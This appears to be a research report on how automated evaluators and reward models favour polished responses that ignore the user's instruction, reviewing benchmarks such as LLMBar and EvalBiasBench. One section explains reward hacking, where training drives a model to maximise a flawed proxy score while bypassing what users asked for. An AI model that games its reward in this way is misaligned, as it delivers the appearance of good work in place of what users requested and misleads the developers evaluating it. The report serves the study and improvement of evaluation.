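# Biases of automated evaluators toward fluent responses that ignore instructions

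## What are automated evaluators, and what counts as favouring fluency over the instruction?

An automated evaluator, or judge, is a model that grades the output of another model. Developers use judges to compare language models, choose among candidate answers and provide a training signal for new models. A judge favours fluency over the instruction when it gives a higher score to a better-written response that follows the instruction less well. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot for one plain sentence telling a tenant that a plumber will repair the boiler on Thursday. One response reads "A plumber will come on Thursday to repair the boiler." Another is a graceful four-paragraph letter about warmth, patience and the duties of a landlord, which mentions the appointment in the third paragraph. A judge that scores the letter higher has favoured fluency, because the letter is better written but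 isn't the one plain sentence the landlord requested.

In this report, the *instruction* is whatever the user asked for, which research papers often call the prompt. An *off-instruction answer* does something other than what the user asked. *Surface quality* means the features that make a text look good regardless of the request, such as fluency, tone, length, formatting and detail.

### Why models grade models

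Human judgment is still the reference standard for open-ended text, but people are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. Researchers first tried to replace them with automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how far an output overlaps with a reference text. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) notes that these metrics require a target that somebody can write down in advance, which most requests to a chatbot don't have. Language models can instead read a request and a response and quickly return a score, a preference or a critique. Researchers now use these judgments to rank models, to reward them during reinforcement learning (training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely) and to filter machine-written training data.

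Evaluations still use code and human graders. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, recommends combining both with model-based graders in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it can reject a valid answer that takes an unexpected form. Model-based graders can handle free-form text, but their output varies from run to run and they need calibration against people. For the boiler request, a few lines of code can count the sentences in a response, but a check for "plain" is much harder to program. The guide also describes how Descript, a maker of video-editing software, built its evaluations around three criteria: don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well. An evaluator that rewards the letter fails to separate the second criterion from the third.

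Some newer judges search the web, run code or inspect files before they decide. You et al. argue that such judges are necessary when the verdict depends on evidence outside the text, such as whether a software patch works. The boiler case requires no outside evidence. The evaluator has the instruction and both responses, so a wrong verdict must come from how it processes them.

### The two kinds of evaluator

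Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, divide evaluators into discriminative and generative judges. A discriminative judge, usually known as a reward model, is a language model that developers have fine-tuned as a classifier. It takes in one instruction and one response and puts out one number. *Reward Auditor* (2025) gives the computation in compact form:

1. Software joins the instruction and the response into a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with a marker at the end of each part.
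2. The language model processes the whole sequence and produces a vector, a long list of numbers, at every position.
3. A linear layer multiplies the vector at the last position by a set of learned weights. The result is the score, r(x, y), where x is the instruction and y the response.

The instruction is therefore always part of the input, but the design doesn't guarantee that it affects the output much. A discriminative judge also scores each response separately, so comparing two responses means subtracting one score from the other afterwards.

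A generative judge is a model that gives its verdict as text. Its input is a *judging prompt*, which contains directions for evaluating, followed by the user's instruction and either one response to grade on an absolute scale or two to choose between. The judge generates its text token by token, often starting with an explanation, and a program then extracts the verdict. Because generation involves sampling, the same input can yield different verdicts. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models with preference data, notes that practitioners commonly set the sampling temperature to zero to reduce this variation.

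Lambert reprints a widely copied judging prompt from MT-Bench, an early test of chatbots. Under this prompt, the judge must choose the assistant that better follows the user's instructions and answers the question, considering factors such as relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge must not let the order or length of the responses influence the outcome, and must give a short explanation followed by A, B, or C for a tie. In the landlord example, the opening criterion favours the plain sentence, while depth, creativity and detail favour the letter. The prompt doesn't specify how much each should count, so that is left to the model.

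### From scores to preferences

Reward models learn from *preference pairs*: two responses to one instruction, with a label saying which is better. The standard way to connect such labels to a numerical score is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every item a positive strength p and sets the probability that item 1 beats item 2 at p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). If each strength is written as e raised to the power of a score r, which may be any number, the formula becomes

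P(y₁ beats y₂ given x) = sigmoid(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 point gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 points gives 0.95. Only the difference matters, so a score of 7 has no meaning by itself.

During training, the model scores both members of a pair. With y_c for the response that the label marks as better (the chosen one) and y_r for the rejected one, the loss is

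loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)).

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the label. It shrinks as the chosen response's lead over the rejected one grows. The loss is about 0.05 when the chosen response leads by 3 points, 0.69 when the two tie, and about 3.05 when the rejected response leads by 3 points. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss over all pairs.

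### Bias and error

An evaluator could reach the wrong verdict on the boiler letter for either of two reasons. It may give weight to elegance where elegance is irrelevant, or it may fail to recognise that four paragraphs do not meet a request for one sentence. These problems need different remedies, because reducing the weight on style will not help an evaluator that cannot tell whether a response meets the request.

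Zhou and colleagues formally distinguish judgment bias from judgment error in the paper that introduces JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark for biases in judges. A judge receives an instruction I, a set of responses and a judging context C, which includes everything else around the comparison, such as the order of the responses. Q(I, R) is the task-related quality of response R under instruction I. Ideally the verdict depends only on these Q values. In practice it may also depend on C and on each response's task-irrelevant attributes Z, such as tone, verbosity or formatting. *Judgment bias* is a systematic change in the verdict when Z or C varies and Q stays fixed. *Judgment error* is a failure to estimate Q itself because the judge lacks knowledge or reasoning ability, without any influence from Z or C.

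Zhou and colleagues illustrate error with simple examples. When the question is the square root of 36, one response gives 6 and another gives 7, explaining just as confidently that 7 multiplied by 7 equals 36. In another example, the user asks what somebody meant by "I was too shy. I just kept the ice there." The speaker meant that they left the awkward silence unbroken, but the rejected response says they tried to start a conversation. A judge that picks the wrong response in either case has missed a false statement or misread a phrase. Earlier benchmarks classed such mistakes as bias, but Zhou and colleagues think this confuses a judge's lack of ability with its preferences. Their examples of bias also contain simple mistakes, but add wording that might sway a judge. "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9" is false, and a judge that ranks it above a plain correct statement because of the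 word "undoubtedly" is biased towards assertiveness.

One weakness of this definition is that whether an attribute belongs to Q or to Z depends on the instruction, which matters more for fluency than for most features. If the landlord had asked for a gracious letter, graciousness would have been part of the task. Rewarding good prose is therefore a bias only when it changes the verdict on a request for which prose quality is irrelevant. To show this bias, a researcher has to decide what the instruction required before looking at what the judge did.

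### An additive picture of the score

A simple piece of bookkeeping shows how the two causes combine. Write the score of a reward model as

r(x, y) = response-only score + instruction-dependent score.

The first part would be the same whatever the instruction was, while the second depends on how the response fits the instruction. This sum is only an illustration, since a neural network does not compute two separate scores and add them. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) still use it as a tool in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, where they call the parts "prompt-free" and "prompt-related" reward. The sum alone does not fix the two parts, because any quantity that depends only on the response could be moved from one to the other. They therefore add a condition. Averaged over the instructions that might have produced a given pair of responses, the preference implied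 by the prompt-related part must equal one half, so that this part favours neither response when the instruction is unknown.

Comparing responses to the same instruction doesn't require a third part that depends on the instruction alone, even though some requests are harder to answer well than others. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) observe in *Poolwise* that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt raises all the scores for that prompt equally, so comparisons between its responses don't change. The amount does matter when developers pool responses to many instructions and keep those with the highest scores.

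Mao and colleagues regard a large gap in the response-only part as a sign of prejudice. This is a fair warning but slightly too strict, because coherent text should score higher than gibberish under almost any instruction. The response-only part becomes a problem when it outweighs a real difference in how well the responses fit the instruction.

Suppose, with invented numbers for the boiler case, that the letter's polish puts it 1.5 points ahead of the plain sentence on the response-only score, but it trails by 2.0 points on the instruction-dependent score. The total difference is 1.5 − 2.0 = −0.5, and the letter wins with probability sigmoid(−0.5) = 0.38, so the evaluator favours the plain sentence. A second evaluator gives polish the same weight but has learned only a tenth of the fit term. The letter now trails by 0.2 on fit, the total difference is 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3, and the letter wins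 with probability 0.79. An evaluator favours the letter whenever it has learned less than three quarters of the fit term.

These probabilities are the model's predictions of how a labeller would choose. Software that uses the scores to pick a winner normally takes the higher one every time, so the difference between 0.38 and 0.79 means that the first evaluator always selects the plain sentence and the second always selects the letter.

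Removing the polish from the letter, so that it is as long and as far off the request as before but no better written than the sentence, separates bias from error:

| Probability that the letter wins | Letter leads by 1.5 on polish | No lead on polish |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator has learned the whole fit term | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Evaluator has learned a tenth of it | 0.79 | 0.45 |

Polish raises the letter's chances in both rows while its fit to the request stays the same, so both evaluators are biased under the formal definition. In the upper row, the bias changes the probability but not the verdict. The right-hand column shows that even without polish, the second evaluator prefers a response that plainly breaks the instruction close to half the time, which is judgment error. Both the bias and the judgment error are necessary for its wrong verdict on the polished letter, but that verdict alone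 doesn't show how much each contributed. Finding out requires varying the polish while holding the fit constant, or changing the instruction while keeping the responses the same.

An evaluator may end up with such a small fit term because of its training, since the Bradley-Terry loss can fall even if the model ignores the instruction. Generative judges don't compute a sum like this, but we can still ask how much surface quality changes their verdicts and how much the instruction does.

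### Best-of-N and reward hacking

An evaluator's bias does more damage when its scores are used to select responses. The simplest form of selection is *best-of-N*, in which a language model generates N responses to one instruction, the evaluator scores them all, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Best-of-N leaves the underlying model unchanged, as Lambert points out, but it changes which responses users receive. Suppose that one response in twenty is a polished letter that ignores the instruction, and that the evaluator scores every such letter above every plain answer. A single response would be a letter 5 percent of the time. With N = 16, 56 percent of batches would contain at least one letter, so the user would receive a letter 56 percent of the time.

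Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the model so that high-scoring responses become more common. The score is then a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines *reward hacking* as behaviour that maximises the proxy reward while degrading or bypassing the intended objective. The survey traces it to Goodhart's law, the observation that an imperfect measure becomes unreliable under strong pressure to optimise it. Reward hacking can arise without any intent to cheat, because training reinforces whatever scores well. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, attribute several familiar defects, including a preference for length, to one tension between the proxy and true quality. In the additive picture, polish is an obvious place for that tension to appear,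 because a model can raise its response-only score with the same habits of style on every request, whereas raising the instruction-dependent score requires working out what each user asked for.

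## Do evaluators choose a polished answer to the wrong instruction?

In 2023, most evaluators chose the polished answer to the wrong instruction. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) ran the first direct test in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. They built LLMBar, which pairs each of 419 instructions with one response that follows it and one that doesn't, and checked whether evaluators picked the right one. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, chose correctly in 93.5% of ordinary pairs. When the wrong response was a well-written answer to a similar but different instruction, its accuracy fell to 64.2%. One reward model scored 17.9% on those pairs, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

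### How LLMBar works

Earlier test sets for judges mostly took random pairs of responses and asked crowd workers which they preferred. The workers agreed only 66% of the time on AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for research on learning from feedback, and 63% on MT-Bench, where guessing would give 50%. In one AlpacaFarm pair, the instruction asks for a yes-or-no question, and the responses are "Did you have lunch today?" and "Did you attend the meeting?" The first is labeled as better, but both follow the instruction, so a judge that prefers the second has made no mistake. Zeng and colleagues discarded this pair and kept only pairs in which one response objectively follows the instruction better.

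The researchers took the 100 *natural* pairs from existing preference datasets and fixed many of them. For example, one instruction asked for a sentence about snowy trees to be "inverted", which could mean several things. The researchers changed it to ask for a syntactic inversion, so that "Covered with snow were the trees" is right and "The trees were not covered with snow" is wrong.

The other 319 pairs are *adversarial*: the wrong response usually has the better surface quality. The largest group, Neighbor, has 134 pairs. One of them came about as follows:

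1. The starting instruction was to calculate the surface area of a cube with side length 4.
2. Software searched the same dataset for the most similar instruction that stayed below a similarity threshold, so that the two were related but distinct. It found "How do you calculate the surface area of a cube?"
3. A weak model, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B tuned to follow instructions, answered the starting instruction. It gave 144, which the researchers corrected to 96.
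4. For the wrong response they took the dataset's own answer to the neighbouring instruction. Depending on the dataset, a stronger OpenAI model or a person had written it. Here it was two sentences explaining the general formula, 6s².

The judge then sees the original instruction with "96" and the two sentences. The longer response is on topic and reads like a helpful tutor's explanation, but it never gives the area of this cube.

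GPTInst (92 pairs) uses the same idea, except that GPT-4 writes the neighbouring instruction and ChatGPT answers it. In one pair, the user asks what "smaller fish to fry" means, and the wrong response explains the familiar idiom "bigger fish to fry". The researchers wrote the Manual group (46 pairs) themselves. One of its questions is what happened in Catalonia on 1 October 2017. The right response says there was an independence referendum, while the wrong one gives a paragraph on the region's location, culture and independence movement without mentioning the referendum.

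GPTOut (47 pairs) has no second instruction. GPT-4 was asked to write a response that looks good but doesn't help, but most of its attempts were either correct or obviously bad. Some labels in the pairs that were kept are debatable. For "Make up a nickname for me", the response marked as better asks the user for an interesting fact about themselves, and the one marked as worse offers the nickname "Nickname". The nickname is feeble, but it is arguably the only response that does what the user asked. Neighbor and GPTInst, which make up 226 of the 319 adversarial pairs, are a cleaner test of whether a judge chooses an answer to the wrong instruction.

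The researchers filtered all adversarial candidates, apparently including the handwritten ones. Four judges based on ChatGPT compared each pair in both orders, giving eight verdicts, and the researchers dropped the pair if most of the verdicts were right. They then checked the remaining pairs by hand. Team members who had not curated the data judged a random sample of 80 pairs, with two people judging each pair. The two agreed on 94% of the pairs (18 of 20 natural and 57 of 60 adversarial). The difference between the responses is therefore clear to an expert told to look for it. Ordinary users might do worse, and Zeng and colleagues remark that people, too, are often drawn to an engaging tone.

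### Scores with the default judging prompt

Under the default prompt, judges must choose which output is better "for the given instruction", without declaring ties or giving explanations. The prompt doesn't specify whether following the instruction matters more than style. Zeng and colleagues also wrote prompts that specified this, and these raised the scores. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. For generative judges, this is the average of two runs, in which they saw every pair in both orders. SteamSHP is a small model trained to predict which of two responses people prefer.

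| Evaluator | Natural | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.5 | 64.2 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 75.0 |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 82.0 | 51.1 | 66.8 | 62.8 | 62.0 |
| Falcon-180B-Chat | 76.0 | 44.4 | 45.1 | 56.4 | 44.6 |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat (Meta) | 77.0 | 19.0 | 25.5 | 55.3 | 30.4 |
| ChatGPT | 79.0 | 17.9 | 29.3 | 43.6 | 37.0 |
| AlpacaFarm reward model, human labels | 70.0 | 38.1 | 30.4 | 51.1 | 32.6 |
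| AlpacaFarm reward model, model labels | 68.0 | 17.9 | 20.7 | 59.6 | 26.1 |
| SteamSHP | 63.5 | 23.1 | 26.1 | 37.2 | 38.0 |

Testing judges only on the natural pairs would have made the weak ones look almost as reliable as the strong ones. LLaMA-2-70B-Chat and PaLM 2 are only 5 points apart on those pairs, but 32 points apart on Neighbor. Strong and weak judges also scored much alike when Zeng and colleagues ran them on MT-Bench and two other older test sets.

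The AlpacaFarm reward model trained on labels from language models did much worse on Neighbor than the one trained on human labels (17.9% against 38.1%). It may have inherited the labelling models' preference for polished answers. However, the gap is smaller on GPTInst and reverses on GPTOut, and two models are too few to show whether machine labels are worse in general.

GPT-4 scored almost the same on Neighbor when it rated each response separately from 0 to 9 as when it compared the two side by side, so side-by-side comparison doesn't cause the problem. With separate ratings it scored 63.8%, counting a tie as half right, and it gave both responses the same rating in about a third of the pairs.

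### Why a score below 50% means more than a score of 80%

A judge that cannot tell which response follows the instruction, and has no other reason to prefer either, will be right about half the time. Over 134 pairs, random guessing would nearly always score between 42% and 58%. The reward model trained on model labels got 24 of the 134 right, or 18%. An evaluator that is wrong this often must be responding to something that tends to accompany the wrong answer.

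A score of 80% is much harder to interpret, because two very different judges could get it. One might recognise the right response in 60% of pairs and guess on the other 40%, getting half of those right. Another might recognise it in 80% of pairs and prefer the polished response in the rest. The first judge makes only what Zhou and colleagues call judgment errors, while the second has a judgment bias.

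A score near 50% can be misleading too, because a judge may always choose whichever response comes first. Zeng and colleagues report how often each judge gave the same verdict in both orders. A verdict that changes with the order is right exactly once, so that figure and the accuracy together determine how the 134 Neighbor pairs divide:

| Judge | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Changed with the order |
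|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79 | 41 | 14 |
| PaLM 2 | 49 | 46 | 39 |
| Falcon-180B-Chat | 20 | 35 | 79 |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 17 | 100 | 17 |
| ChatGPT | 6 | 92 | 36 |

Falcon's 44.4% is mostly an effect of the order in which the responses were presented. LLaMA-2, however, chose the wrong response in both orders in 100 of 134 pairs. Even GPT-4 did so in 41 pairs, which can't be seen from its 64.2% accuracy alone.

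A score far below 50% means that a judge tends to prefer the wrong answer, but it doesn't identify the cause. In a side experiment, Zeng and colleagues had judges check two-digit additions in base 9, where 8 + 1 is written 10. GPT-4 scored 21.3%. Neither answer to a sum is more polished than the other, so the likely cause is the habit of adding in base 10. On Neighbor, polish is the obvious explanation because the wrong responses were constructed to have it, but they also tend to be longer and more detailed, and LLMBar doesn't separate these features.

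Another side experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the instruction. The instructions asked for an *unhelpful* response, so the judge had to choose the worse-looking text. LLaMA-2 scored 5.9%, compared with 99.2% on a companion set of normal requests, even though the judging prompt told it to prioritise following the instruction. It almost always chose the helpful response, even when the instruction asked for the opposite. GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the requests for unhelpful responses and 100% on the normal ones.

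GPT-4 did poorly on instructions with word-level constraints, choosing correctly 46.6% of the time. The researchers took a plain response and a better-looking one, then searched for a rule that only the plain response satisfied. They added the rule to the instruction and stated that it took priority over quality. Inability to check the rule probably matters more here than on Neighbor, since checking can require counting words or characters, which language models of that period did badly.

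### Why LLMBar cannot give an error rate

The filter makes LLMBar a sensitive test, but it also means that 64.2% does not measure how often GPT-4 judged correctly in ordinary use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers write 1,000 candidate pairs and the filtering judge gets 50 wrong. Those 50 become the test. A second judge also gets 50 of the 1,000 wrong, including 40 of the test pairs. It is right on 95% of the full set but 20% of the test. A third judge that also makes 50 mistakes, but independently of the filtering judge, would score about 95% on both.

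An evaluator's score on the filtered pairs therefore depends heavily on how far it shares the weaknesses of the judge used to filter them. ChatGPT was almost certain to score low, because the researchers kept the pairs it had judged wrongly. LLaMA-2 and the reward models were not used for filtering, so their low scores are evidence of a shared weakness. They chose the same wrong responses as ChatGPT, which would not happen if their mistakes were unrelated. The scores don't measure how often such responses occur in practice, and few chatbots asked for the area of a cube would explain a formula and stop there. The natural pairs are closer to real use, but they were also selected, because the researchers removed every pair without a clear winner.

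### EvalBiasBench and three ways to misread a task

Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, started from the mistakes that several judges made on existing test sets. They looked for patterns in these mistakes and tested each suspected pattern on further examples. Six were confirmed and became the categories of EvalBiasBench, a set of 80 pairs that the team selected from test sets, edited or wrote from scratch. The team also built the OffsetBias training data to counteract these biases. Three other suspected biases failed the check because examples of them didn't mislead most judges. These were preferences for bullet points, for wording that repeats the instruction, and for a friendly tone.

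Three of the categories cover wrong responses that are attractive because of their greater length, their concrete details, such as citations and figures, or their use of familiar facts where the instruction required less familiar ones. In the other three, the wrong response is based on a misreading of the task. Further cases involving the landlord from the boiler example can illustrate each category.

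In an empty-reference case, the instruction refers to missing material. For example, a landlord writes "Summarise the tenant's email below" but forgets to paste the email. A good response says the email is missing, while a bad one gives a tidy summary of an invented email about a leaking tap.

In *content continuation*, the instruction comes with a text to work on, and the bad response continues the text instead of following the instruction. For example, a landlord asks for spelling corrections to a half-finished letter to a tenant, and the response supplies the letter's next paragraph.

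In a *nested instruction* case, the text to work on contains its own question or request, and the bad response answers that. The landlord asks for a French translation of "When will the boiler be repaired?" and receives the answer "On Thursday." Park and colleagues consider this harder than continuation because the bad response follows an instruction, but not the main one.

To keep length from deciding the outcome, the researchers edited the pairs outside the length category so that neither response was more than twice as long as the other. Each judge evaluated every pair in both orders, for 160 verdicts in total. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts for four generative judges and, in the last two rows, two reward models.

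| Evaluator | Empty reference | Content continuation | Nested instruction | All six categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0 | 100.0 | 91.7 | 86.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 65.4 | 95.8 | 66.7 | 75.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 30.8 | 87.5 | 33.3 | 45.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 3.8 | 62.5 | 12.5 | 33.7 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 84.6 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 60.0 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 84.6 | 91.7 | 41.7 | 53.8 |

GPT-4o scored 86.9% overall, though its accuracy was uneven. It never preferred a continued text, but only half of its empty-reference verdicts were correct, well behind two much weaker reward models. On LLMBar, GPT-4o gave the same verdict in both orders about nine times in ten. If it was equally consistent here, it reliably preferred an invented summary in about half the empty-reference pairs, rather than giving inconsistent verdicts on all of them.

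These percentages come from small samples. Empty reference has 13 pairs, so GPT-4o's score is 13 correct verdicts out of 26, and random guessing would usually give between 8 and 18. Mixtral's single correct verdict is clear evidence of a pull towards the invented content, but GPT-3.5's 8 could just about be chance. Polish may also not be what attracts a judge in these pairs. A response that asks for the missing email can look like a refusal, and a judge may mark it down for giving no answer, regardless of how well the alternative is written.

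One comparison suggests that training a judge on ordinary preference data can raise its overall score but make it worse at spotting responses that misread the task. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 268,000 examples of human preference data. Its overall score rose from 51.2% to 66.3%, mostly because it was no longer misled by long responses. Its score fell from 61.5% to 34.6% on empty reference and from 41.7% to 29.2% on nested instructions. These drops amount to only seven and three verdicts, so they are weak evidence at most. The same training doubled the model's accuracy on LLMBar's Neighbor pairs, from 32.1% to 64.2%.

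### Newer judges on LLMBar

*REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested 38 language models on LLMBar. Its judging prompt included rules meant to prevent bias, so its results are not comparable with the default-prompt results. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, scored highest on the adversarial set, at 88.6%. GPT-4o scored 84.5% and Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B scored 83.1%. A reward model, Nemotron-4-340B, scored 84.6%, so a discriminative judge can do well on these pairs too. Specialised training did not always help, however. Prometheus 2, a generative judge fine-tuned from Mixtral 8x7B, scored 37.3%, while Mixtral itself scored 58.9%.

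The results for models of different sizes help separate inability from bias. Llama 2 7B scored 42.5% on the natural pairs and 49.5% on the adversarial ones, so it could hardly judge at all. The 13B version scored 65.0% and 36.4%, and the 70B version 80.0% and 32.4%. The larger models were better at recognising a good response in natural pairs, but they chose the polished wrong answer more often in adversarial ones. In the Tulu 2 family, the adversarial score fell from 46.9% at 7B to 38.6% at 13B, then rose to 58.0% at 70B. A plausible explanation is that models learn what good answers generally look like before they learn to check an answer against the request, so a moderately capable judge can be more biased than a very weak one.

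LLMBar is probably close to saturated for the best models. In 2024, o1-mini was only about six points short of the 95% at which experts agreed with one another on the adversarial pairs, and several generations of frontier models have been released since. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested thirteen models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-Chat, on the adversarial set. Models that made more mistakes there also tended to change their verdicts more often on a separate set of questions when the same two answers appeared in reverse order (a rank correlation of 0.80). LLMBar could therefore still rank these judges, but they included much weaker models such as Llama 3.1 8B, so the correlation doesn't show that the set can still distinguish between the best ones.

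Small judges could still improve considerably. In *VERA*, Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on about 100,000 judged pairs. On LLMBar's adversarial set, the judges scored 56.1% and 55.0% respectively, barely above chance. Further training on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, brought them to 59.6% and 57.1%. The researchers' own method uses a model's internal activations to estimate which of its verdicts are unreliable, then gives the mistakes among those verdicts more weight in training. With this method, the scores rose to 65.0% and 70.2%. In 2023, GPT-4 had averaged 73.1% across the set's four groups, with the default prompt and no training as a judge.

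## How much does a score depend on the instruction at all?

An evaluator's score depends heavily on the instruction when a response answers a completely different request, but much less when every response is on topic and only one suits the request. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored each response against the request it was written for and against four random requests. On one dataset, the thirteen evaluators they tested this way scored 86 to 99% of responses highest against their original request. On RMGAP, a benchmark in which all the responses address the same topic in different styles, the best evaluator picked the suitable response in only 70% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if it ignored the request.

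Both results come from keeping the responses fixed and changing the instruction, which researchers can delete, replace or reword. Any change in a response's score must then come from the change in the instruction. In the boiler example, replacing the landlord's request with "Write the tenant a gracious letter about Thursday's repair" should make an evaluator switch its preference from the plain sentence to the letter.

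### Deleting the question

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that the question has little effect on the scores that reward models for mathematics give to solutions. The researchers tested two Skywork models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and two Llama models with 8 billion each. These models learn from solutions labelled correct or incorrect, unlike Bradley-Terry reward models, and their score r estimates the probability that a solution is correct. Three of the four are process reward models, which score each step of a solution, and for these the researchers used the score of the last step.

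The main experiment used the smaller Skywork model and four sets of maths problems: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH500, OlympiadBench and GaoKao-2023-En. It had four steps:

1. A language model wrote 32 solutions to each question.
2. The reward model scored each solution together with its question, giving r.
3. The researchers altered the question or the solution, and the reward model scored the input again, giving r*.
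4. They calculated |r − r*|, the size of the change.

Deleting the question generally changed the scores least. Cutting the second half of the solution often changed them more, and cutting everything except the final answer changed them most. Shuffling the questions, so that each solution appeared with the wrong one, had a moderate effect. Replacing the numbers in the question with random ones had a larger effect, especially on GSM8K.

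The researchers also used the reward models for best-of-N selection. Given 16 solutions per question from a 7-billion-parameter maths model, the smaller Skywork model chose correctly an average of 66.5% of the time across four test sets. When it wasn't shown the question, the figure was 66.1%, and with no reward model it was 64.4%. Xu and colleagues concluded that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent and rely little on understanding the problem.

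The results for all four reward models make the question look more important. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers in best-of-8 selection. The Skywork models scored solutions from the 7-billion-parameter maths model, and the Llama models scored solutions from a much weaker 1-billion-parameter model.

| Reward model | No selection | With the question | Question deleted | Questions shuffled |
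|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 65.2 |
| Skywork 7B | 64.4 | 66.7 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| Llama 8B, scores the whole solution | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 8B, scores each step | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

The maths model was already so accurate that selection could add only about two points, which left little room for the question to matter. Selection helped the weaker model much more, and deleting the question removed 3.0 of the 10.4 points gained with the first Llama reward model. Across the four models, the loss ranged from 11% to 39% of the gain. The small differences are also noisy. On MATH500, the smaller Skywork model chose correct solutions more often without the question (86.4% against 84.6%), probably by chance.

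Even a negligible loss wouldn't show that these models would accept an answer to the wrong question. All eight candidates are attempts at the same problem, and many of their mistakes are algebra or arithmetic slips visible in the solution itself. A worked solution also tends to repeat the quantities in the question, so deleting the question may remove little information. Suppose a chatbot wrote the landlord eight one-sentence messages, one of which said the plumber would come "on Thursday, 31 February". A judge could reject that message without seeing the request, but that wouldn't show whether the judge would prefer the four-paragraph letter. Xu and colleagues' candidates included no equivalent of the letter, which would be something like an elegant solution to a different problem.

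The shuffled questions are better evidence, and they suggest that the scores do depend on the question. With the wrong question attached, the Llama reward models selected slightly worse solutions than no selection would have given. Shuffling would have had no effect if the scores didn't depend on the question. But the experiment doesn't show that a mismatch lowers the score, because |r − r*| is the same for a rise and a fall. The selection results don't show it either, because all eight candidates were paired with the same wrong question.

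Altering the numbers in a question moved the scores more than substituting a different question did, which suggests a weakness. A correct solution to one problem is rarely correct for another, so an ideal evaluator would score almost every solution near zero after either change. The reward model may be better at detecting a contradiction between two sets of figures than a solution that belongs to another problem.

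Deleting the question can improve a generative judge's verdicts. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked a judge to detect false answers in HaluEval, a dataset that pairs correct answers with invented ones. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of false answers it flagged and the share of correct answers it left alone) was 64.5% when it saw the question and the answer, and 79.0% when it saw only the answer. It wrongly flagged 54% of the correct answers with the question and 20% without it. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question led the judge to form its own answer and reject anything different. The two judging prompts also differed in wording, so the question may not be the whole cause. If it is, the verdicts depended strongly on the question and were less accurate because of it.

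### Replacing the instruction

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski recorded whether scores rose or fell, which |r − r*| leaves out. They used 519 prompts from HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated chatbot responses, and scored each response with its own prompt and with four random prompts from the set. They also scored each response with three related prompts, which a language model wrote to ask for something else on a similar subject. The table shows how often a response scored higher with its own prompt than with any of the four random ones, and how far the average score fell with a wrong prompt. The falls are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely each model's scores normally vary.

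| Reward model | Own prompt scored highest | Fall with a random prompt | Fall with a related prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 99% | 3.16 | 2.16 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 3.60 | 2.55 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 99% | 3.65 | 1.90 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 99% | 3.25 | 2.16 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 94% | 3.37 | 1.77 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 88% | 1.09 | 1.08 |

An evaluator that ignored the prompt would be right 20% of the time, so none of these models ignores it. But for five of the six, the fall was 29% to 48% smaller when the wrong prompt was related to the right one. Most of LLMBar's adversarial pairs, including the one about the cube, contain this kind of mismatch.

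Any part of a score that depends only on the prompt cancels out when two responses to the same prompt are compared, but not when one response is scored with two prompts. To test for this effect, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced each response with a fixed reply, "Thank you for your question. I will do my best to help." The original prompt then beat all four random ones only 19 to 21% of the time, as chance predicts, so the high percentages in the table reflect how well response and prompt match. With the related prompts, chance is 25%, but DPA-Mistral and the older Skywork model scored the original prompt highest 43% and 47% of the time. Part of their fall in the last column therefore does not depend on the response.

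The researchers also estimated separately how much a score depended on the response itself and on whether the response was paired with its own prompt. The effect of the pairing was 4 to 18 times as large as that of the response. This doesn't rule out an evaluator dominated by its response-only score, because the comparison includes very unsuitable pairings, such as a recipe given in reply to a programming question. In best-of-N, every candidate was written for the instruction at hand, so the candidates differ much less in how well they match it, and polish can still decide between them.

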